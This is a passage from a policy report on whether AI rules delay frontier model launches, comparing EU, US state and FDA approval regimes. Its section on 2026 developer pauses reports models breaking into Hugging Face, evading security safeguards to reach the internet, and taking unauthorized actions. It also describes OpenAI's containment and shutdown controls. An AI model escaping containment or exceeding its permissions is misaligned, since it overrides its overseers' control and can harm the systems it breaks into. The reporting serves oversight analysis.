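| Live Translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition law |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks | No specific law |
| OpenAI's Sora video tool | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | No specific law |

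The Irish privacy regulator said Google hadn't given it enough information about how its Bard chatbot would handle Europeans' data. In June 2024, the regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. When Meta decided to keep its new image-reading models out of Europe, it complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta told Axios that its problem was using Europeans' data under privacy law, not the AI Act. Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 was also about privacy.

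Apple's case is unusually clear because the same software reached some of its devices on time. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to make iPhones and iPads work with rivals' products. That law didn't cover Mac computers in the same way, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024, at first only in English. If the AI Act had been the obstacle, it should have delayed the Mac version too.

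OpenAI's two delays may have been related to the AI Act. Some users suspected that Advanced Voice Mode was delayed because of the Act's ban on recognizing people's emotions at work and in schools. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and the product reached the EU before the ban took effect in February 2025. But companies prepare for laws before they take effect, so the dates don't rule out this explanation.

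All but one of these gaps began before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and Apple attributed the other to competition law. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe at the same time as elsewhere, five days after the duties took effect. This is weak evidence about the rules as they are now, because the Commission couldn't yet fine companies for breaching the duties. By December 2026, it had had that power for only four months.

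A delay in one region also costs a company less than a delay everywhere. If Europe accounts for a fifth of a product's revenue, launching there 12 weeks late costs about as much as launching worldwide two and a half weeks late. Europeans still go without the product for the full 12 weeks, and some will start using a different one.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws are closer to a duty to publish than to China's registration rule. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Since the institute usually opposes heavy regulation, this support suggests that the laws are not what most opponents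 of required testing fear.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some parts in 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Report on each new frontier model | By launch | By launch | By launch |
| Report of a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
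| Fixed wait before launch | None | None | None |

All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside testers, and publish the summary "before, or concurrently with" the launch. A system card meets this requirement, so a company that already publishes one on launch day may have little to add.

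California law now requires large developers to publish a safety report by the time they launch a model above the law's threshold. This rule would have affected GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose developers published their safety documents weeks or months after launch. If a developer's staff needed two weeks after the last test to write the report, the launch would be delayed by two weeks, but they could avoid most of that delay by writing while the tests were running.

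The report can be due before a model is generally available. The laws count a model as deployed once an outside party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A limited preview for paying customers would normally count as deployment. OpenAI published separate system cards for the preview and general release of GPT-5.6, which is consistent with a careful reading of the law.

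California's SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI launched a model that its own framework barred it from releasing, the state could sue. The law can therefore indirectly require a developer to hold a model back, but only under conditions the developer wrote. The developer can change those conditions, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company worried about lawsuits may make fewer firm promises.

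The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly the same wording for reports on new models. The state's earlier version was tougher because it banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendments removed this ban. They also brought the law closer to California's and moved enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

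Illinois went furthest by requiring an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Developers don't have to wait for the audit before launching a model. Advocates had also wanted audits in the other two states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The audit requirement's later start gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise.

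From January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a fee before it can operate in Illinois. The statement identifies the company and its owners, and the company must renew it every year or when something important changes. A company that forgets to file could be barred from launching in Illinois, but it doesn't need a new statement for every model.

None of the three states requires a developer to give the government a model to test before launch. A public-radio page dated December 2026 appears to be a redated 2024 story about California becoming the first state to require such tests. The bill in that story, SB 1047, would have required safety plans before training and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called its successor,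 SB 53, narrower and "light-touch", because it only requires developers to explain their safety practices, without prescribing a particular standard.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that governors elsewhere also vetoed or derailed broader bills they considered too hard on the industry, and that lawmakers came back with narrower ones. The laws that passed are the ones least likely to delay a launch, so their record provides little evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

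### Releases before and after SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the leading developers' releases in 2025 can be compared with those in 2026 up to early December. This rough count covers only the main models of the two largest developers, and excludes cheaper versions and models available only to selected partners.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 (Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5) | 6 (Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 and Fable 5) |
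| OpenAI | 5 (GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2) | 5 (GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Releases increased, even though the 2026 column is missing most of a month and includes two government holds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with one co-writer who has since joined Anthropic, also found that AI had made "striking advances" in the year after California passed the law. Either finding would be hard to explain if the law had seriously slowed development.

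These counts don't show that SB 53 sped up releases, or even that it had no effect. Counts this small can differ by three by chance. They also depend on how companies label their releases, since a company can release a modest improvement as Opus 4.7 or save it for a bigger launch. Releases were already becoming more frequent before 2026, and there might have been 12 without the law. Every leading American developer sells in California, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with.

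Companies had also changed their behavior before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most already published safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, and the governor had signed the law three months earlier. If the law delayed a launch, the delay could have come in the fall of 2025, while the company was preparing its paperwork.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also warns that a broad legal definition of "frontier" models burdens fairly harmless ones, while a narrow definition misses riskier ones. A threshold based on computing power also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations this year and better methods cut that by two thirds next year, the developer could then build an equally capable model with about 0.7 × 10^26 operations, and the law wouldn't cover it. Some of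 the models in the table may not have met the legal definition of "frontier".

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks what they say. They argue that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. The state could also collect developers' planned launch dates, which would be more useful than counting releases.

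### What compliance costs

There are few serious estimates of what these rules cost a frontier developer. The best-known European figures are for other products. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 into line with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's price. A frontier model costs thousands of times more and is subject to different requirements, so the percentage doesn't apply to it.

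Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at a technology think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected to how Mueller used their numbers. They pointed out that the 17% overhead behind the estimate applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no existing quality controls. Both sides wrote before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models.

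In 2025, the policy analyst Will Rinehart used several AI models to estimate the work needed to comply with New York's original RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the first year would cost about $210,000 to $560,000. AI-generated estimates are not strong evidence, and these vary widely, but even ten times the highest first-year cost would be under $6 million.

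A deliberately high estimate gives a similar result. If a developer employed 30 people full time on compliance in all the states and Europe, at $500,000 each, and paid an auditor $5 million, the total would be $20 million a year. Anthropic spends about $70 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so compliance would add about 0.03%. For a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue. It could probably manage with fewer people, but the burden would still be much heavier for a small company.

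The fines in the state laws are small for the biggest companies too. Illinois fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. At its November run rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The fine wouldn't stop a developer that wanted to launch before its report was ready, though the developer might worry about the publicity or how investors would see a lawsuit from the state. Only the attorney general can bring such a case.

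Critics worry more that many states will pass conflicting laws. An essay on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that training one frontier model for California and another for everyone else would be "a billion dollar undertaking", and that developers can't afford 50 training runs. This would be a serious cost, and each run could take months. But developers would need separate runs only if states gave them incompatible instructions on how to train their models. California, New York and Illinois have instead copied much of one another's wording, and a developer can use nearly the same report in all three.

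Future laws might not fit together as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, finds broad agreement on the outline but disagreement about definitions and which companies to cover. Illinois has already tried to address part of this problem by letting developers meet its requirements by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as that rule includes independent audits.

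## Medicines: how approval deadlines changed launch dates and research spending

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that developers should release new AI models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the tech industry and others in the White House objected, and the June order ruled out licensing. Economists have studied drug approval for decades, so the evidence on its delays is much better than the evidence on delays from any AI rule.

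### How a medicine gets approved

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. It gives the drug to 20–80 people to look for side effects, then to as many as a few hundred to see whether it works, and then to hundreds or thousands to confirm both. The FDA must review the results and approve the drug before the company can sell it. Getting from early research to approval takes more than a decade on average, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

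High-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, have needed similar approval since 1976. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trials for 27 innovative devices lasted a median of three years. Most of the waiting therefore happens before the FDA's review begins.

### Fees in return for deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA had too few reviewers, and many new medicines reached patients in other countries first, according to BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees if all the money went to improving reviews and the FDA committed to targets for finishing them. The usual target became ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to Friends of Cancer Research. Companies pay for a review whatever its result. The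 FDA can meet its deadline by asking for more data, so approval may take longer than the target.

Pharmaceutical Executive published the FDA's figures for the first years of the law.

| When companies applied | Median time to approval |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 23 months |
| Fiscal years 1993 and 1994 | 19 to 20 months |
| Fiscal year 1995 | 16.3 months |
| Fiscal year 1996 | 12 months |

Other estimates of the wait for approval before the law range from 22 to 29 months, probably because they cover different drugs and use different averages. The wait fell by about half on all of these estimates.

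Approvals were already getting faster before 1992, but Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that the law sped them up well beyond that trend. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, found that companies also became more likely to launch new drugs in the United States first. But bringing a drug to market takes over a decade, so eleven months is less than a tenth of the total. *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000) found that this total had hardly changed.

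Faster approval may also have encouraged research, which is the link opponents of required AI testing have in mind. John Vernon and colleagues estimated in 2009 that cutting approval times by 10% raised drug companies' research spending by roughly 1% to 2%. If that is right, halving the wait raised spending by perhaps 5% to 10%, a small effect for a change of almost a year.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Berndt and colleagues found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, while Olson linked faster reviews to more serious side effects. Harvard's Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's group corrected some of it but stood by the finding. Tomas Philipson's team estimated that faster access had saved 140,000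 to 310,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. So the law probably did more good than harm, even if reviewers sometimes rushed to meet a deadline.

### The first device of its kind waits longer

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 FDA-approved high-risk devices that companies had submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts such devices into narrow groups called product codes. The first device in a code spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the first one submitted after its approval.

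The delay does not seem to come from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. Stern found that being the first heart device in a new FDA product code added five to seven months to approval, even when the technology was familiar. The FDA had, for example, given some later implantable defibrillators a new code because their design had changed, although it already knew how defibrillators worked. Being the first device to do a particular job in the body added no detectable delay, but the sample was fairly small.

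Written standards seem to have mattered more. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a tube that holds a heart artery open and releases medicine, in 2002. It published its criteria for judging these stents only in 2008, after approving four of them. Stern studied four sets of published criteria and found that they cut approval times by about six months, or 41%. Only 15 devices in this part of the study came after the criteria were published, and the FDA may have chosen to write criteria for devices that were getting easier to review anyway. Stern tried to allow for this possibility by comparing the devices with similar ones that had no published criteria.

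The results for drugs support the same explanation. Drug applications have a well-defined format, and among 693 drugs, the earlier ones of each type got approval slightly faster than the later ones.

Stern estimated that the extra wait for a pioneering device cost about 7% of the total cost of bringing it to market. Small private companies were less likely to go first, though the evidence for this difference is weak. By one definition, they made 10% of the pioneering devices and 19% of the later ones. A company with little cash has good reason to let a richer rival go first and find out what the regulator requires.

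### Long trials and missing cancer drugs

A US patent lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it, and drug companies usually apply before they test a drug on people. Each year of trials therefore leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) asked in *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* whether this steers companies away from drugs that need long trials.

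"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. The trial for advanced cancer took 3 years, because patients die soon enough for researchers to tell whether a treatment extends their lives. The trial for early cancer took 18 years, which would use up nearly a whole patent. A private company paid for the short trial and the government paid for the long one.

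The same pattern appears in a register of cancer trials going back to the 1970s.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer still in one place | about 70% | just over 6,000 |
| People who might get cancer (prevention) | – | fewer than 500 |

Companies might do more research on advanced cancer because they have better ideas for treating it, or because demand for the drugs is higher. To check this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukemias and lymphomas, where the FDA often accepts blood counts as evidence instead of waiting for survival data. Trials for these cancers can be short even when patients live a long time, and among them, patients with better survival prospects did not get less research. Shorter trials are also cheaper, which could explain part of the result. But the bias against long trials was stronger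 in privately funded research than in public research, as you would expect if patents were part of the cause.

Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of this bias. The figure depends on how much good the missing research would have done, which nobody can observe. Congress already extends some patents by up to five years to make up for review time and half the time spent on human trials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, but this only partly solves the problem.

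*Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) found that measuring how long a cancer stays under control, instead of how long patients live, shortened studies by 11 months on average. However, a drug can pass such a test without helping anyone live longer.

### What buyers gain from stricter tests

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared heart stents in the United States and Europe from 2004 to 2013. Europe required less testing, and its doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe 10 months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents the FDA approved, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe.

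Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers were testing them for the FDA. European hospitals gradually used these stents more, and usage became steadier. Neither change happened with stents that weren't in US trials. The most likely explanation is that doctors trusted the tested stents more as evidence came in.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to weigh this benefit against the delay and the smaller choice of stents. They estimated that at least six more months of testing would raise the total benefit to European buyers and sellers by 5% to 8%, and that US rules were about as strict as they should have been. Hospitals learned almost nothing from ordinary use because nobody was systematically linking each stent to the patient's outcome, so the extra testing was valuable. If monitoring after sale could provide as much information as a trial at no extra cost,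 it would raise the total benefit by up to 19%.

Strict review isn't worthwhile for every product, however. Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, found that easing the rules for some medical devices led to more and better inventions, especially from small firms, with no increase in severe harm. Legal liability and standards that apply after a product is on sale seem to have provided some of the protection that the earlier review did.

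### How well the comparison fits AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026. He said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars of work and that AI should face at least as much, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A billion dollars is about five days of Anthropic's expenses at its third-quarter rate. The leading developers could afford that, but years of trials would be much harder to accept, because several newer models would come out before the first model finished its trials.

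Even a short delay can be expensive for a product that goes out of date quickly. If a drug would have 12 years of patent left with immediate FDA approval, a ten-month review uses up 7% of that time. If a developer expects to sell an AI model for six months before a rival overtakes it, a one-month delay uses up 17% of that time.

But the problem that Budish and colleagues found would be much smaller under a rule that delayed all AI developers equally, because a patent expires on a fixed date, while a model keeps its lead until a better one arrives. The problem could return if only some models faced a long review. For example, if hacking skills triggered the review, developers might put less effort into them, which would reduce the danger but also leave defenders with weaker tools.

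Models also change after release, whereas an approved pill stays the same. Anthropic added a new classifier to address a weakness in Fable 5 within weeks of its launch, and having to get approval first could have delayed the fix. The FDA has some experience with this problem, having approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Since 2022, US law has let makers of such devices get planned changes approved in advance. Emergency fixes to a frontier model would need an even faster process.

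The measure of success is the hardest part of the drug system to copy. A cancer trial can count how many patients survive, but nobody can ethically run a trial to see how many people a model would help to make a pathogen. AI testers use substitutes such as hacking challenges, much as cancer researchers use blood counts. But nobody can yet check hacking scores against actual disasters the way researchers can check blood counts against later survival. The classified benchmark in the June order is a start, and Just Security called it part of "the scaffolding" for a mandatory system, but it covers only cyber capabilities.

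In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. *Certified Safe* cites their paper but still recommends "earnest consideration" of approval rules, after the government has built up the ability to apply them.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) rejects an FDA for AI because officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. Yet he thinks the informal process of June 2026 was worse in some ways. The FDA must give technical reasons for its decisions, but nobody told the public what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Stern's findings support this complaint. A model with a new kind of dangerous ability is like the first device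 in a product code, and its developer could wait months while officials decide how to judge it. The government could publish the standard for passing and still keep the test questions secret.

The lesson about staff applies most directly to AI. The FDA got faster after fees paid for more reviewers, whereas the June order cut the review window to 30 days without directly adding anyone to CAISI. Suppose developers submit three models a month and each review occupies 20 testers for a month. At $500,000 a year each, the 60 testers would cost $30 million a year, or about $830,000 per model. In the earlier example of a model with six months on sale, a delay cost the developer $1 billion a month, or roughly $33 million a day, so a fee that shortened the wait by even one day would save the developer far more than it cost. A small developer might struggle to pay the fee, but the FDA offers a precedent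 for waiving it, as it can do for a small company's first drug.

Carpenter's work on deadlines suggests that if testers have 30 days and find something worrying on day 28, they will be under pressure to let the model through. The FDA's reviewers can ask for more data and keep a drug off the market in the meantime. Under the June order, testers can ask for more time, but the developer may launch anyway.

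## The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times in the second half of 2026, although no rule required it. Most of these pauses affected training. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, which is called pretraining. It later practices tasks and gets rewards for good results, which is called reinforcement learning (RL).

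| Developer and date | Stage | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Training | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Training | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold that day |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
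| OpenAI, 28 September | Release | GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced that day |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Training | Pretraining of its next generation | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Release | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | During further tests and work on controls |

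### OpenAI's two training pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon let models run code again in a safer way, then checked the other jobs one by one. During the two-week reinforcement learning (RL) pause, staff strengthened the sealed environments in which models train and attacked those environments to find weaknesses. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

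The limited preview of Astra began 16 days after that announcement. The pause may have delayed the preview by up to two weeks, but OpenAI also spent part of August checking whether the model's "Critical" rating was correct.

The second pause began after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI announced the pause on 26 September, and it also covered running the newest models with tools (罗, 2026, *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*). Sales continued during the pause, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after the date it later gave for the start of the pause.

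OpenAI did hold back one product that month, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Researchers found a problem and the company kept the model back, which is what a pre-release test is meant to achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, so customers waited at most about ten weeks for a newer version.

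### OpenAI's new review steps

OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It now runs frontier training without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the containment to look for weaknesses.

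A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, staff had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause a job. The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system has given the order, so they don't include any time spent checking for a false alarm.

A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI wants each review to draw on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run, but admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration.

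A review like this can take an afternoon or a month, so its effect on launch dates depends on how the company runs it. It may add almost no delay if staff write the safety case while the model is training, but they may have to repeat weeks of work if they find a gap in the evidence at the end.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training environments after incidents with its own models. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized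 actions* (2026) reported.

Amodei announced the longer delay in an essay on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

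The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to pretrain. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly described it as a delay to a model's public release. The essay that announced the six-week delay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, a pause that had pushed back some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) is therefore a correct headline, as long as readers don't take it to refer to the six-week delay.

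The release delay is the better comparison with required testing, because it holds back finished or nearly finished models until safeguards improve. Customers won't notice the pretraining delay until some time in 2027, when the next generation may arrive six weeks later than it otherwise would have. In the meantime, Anthropic can use the computers for other work.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. During those two weeks, it can still sell the model or use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require speed limits on this kind of research, and he presented the wait as a small first step.

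The progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up its researchers. Suppose they work 20% faster with it than with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days of progress. If the new model doubles their speed, they lose 7 days, and if it makes them ten times faster, they lose 12.6. The wait therefore slows a company most when its models are best at improving their successors, which is the danger Amodei has in mind.

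The two-week wait is also much longer than the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. That model's most worrying behavior appeared only after the review, so a longer one might have caught it. But Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and it called the wait an experiment, so it could abandon the practice.

### Why they paused after refusing to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of an open letter cited that decision in criticizing the company in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He distinguishes stopping from slowing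 down.

Amodei gave his reasons for slowing down in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He also thought the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

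Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could observe models that deceive and break rules, so extra time had become useful.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in welcoming the essay and called it a step in the right direction.

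OpenAI paused training after its agents entered other people's systems and accessed government websites without authorization. Continuing as before would have risked another break-in, so the pauses were largely meant to fix the problem. They are weaker evidence that a company is willing to give up a lead than Anthropic's delay, which followed no incident.

Anthropic was giving up less than it would have a few months earlier, though. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by a similar amount in the fall. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic's, and OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold for longer than two weeks. RogerDearnaley also suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic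 would lose less ground from a six-week pause than its public warnings about the race would suggest.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. He thinks American models lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and the delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that.

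Politics probably mattered too. Democrats had just won the House of Representatives, and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company that expects new rules can influence them by showing what it is already willing to do.

### Too small, or too convenient?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants a far longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it argued that making the risks very small would take many years. Because the US is nowhere near that far ahead of China, the group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. The six-week delay is short even by Amodei's own standard, since in September he had hoped for an extra "year or two".

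Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected to how companies choose their pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought companies still lacked serious controls they should have used the time to build.

Outsiders cannot easily verify a pause. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. METR, SecureBio and Accenture might be able to check, because Anthropic has given them "employee-like access", but the public would learn the answer only if those organizations could publish it.

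OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to welcome a pause. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals while Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If a pause let the company move computing power from training to customers, the added revenue would partly make up for slower research.

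罗 raised a different suspicion, that the companies calling for a slowdown are the ones in the lead, and that limiting everyone would make it harder for the rest to catch up. This is a reasonable objection to the industry-wide limits that Amodei and Altman want, but it doesn't apply to a delay that only Anthropic accepts, because such a delay shrinks Anthropic's lead.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains more broadly that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that by racing to build the most capable AI, it pushes others to race too. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

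The stock market listings give some reason to be suspicious of the timing of the pauses. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after selling $81.3 billion of shares. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" on it, which could mean before or after the sale. If Anthropic had announced the delay first, buyers could have taken it into account. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI and gave unfinished safety work as the reason, according to 罗. But he had told staff in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, that he was leaning toward 2027, so safety can't have been his only reason.

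### Anthropic's shares after the announcement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so investors had known a market price for only 11 days when Amodei published his essay.

| Date | Share price | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00, offer price | – |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% |
| 23 to 27 November | $73.85 at the lowest | Technology shares had been falling for weeks |
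| 27 November | about $91.85 at the close | A rise of at least 10% that day |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Amodei's essay |
| 3 December | $123.18 at the highest | News about encryption |

The figures for the first day come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported a 15.9% gain on 30 November, which implies the closing price for 27 November. Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026) reported that shares in two other companies tied to the AI boom, Nvidia and Oracle, which rents out computing power, fell while Anthropic's rose.

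The company's shares rose by almost a sixth on the day it announced that it was delaying its next generation of models and holding back releases. Investors therefore probably didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, though they didn't necessarily like it.

### What an event study can show

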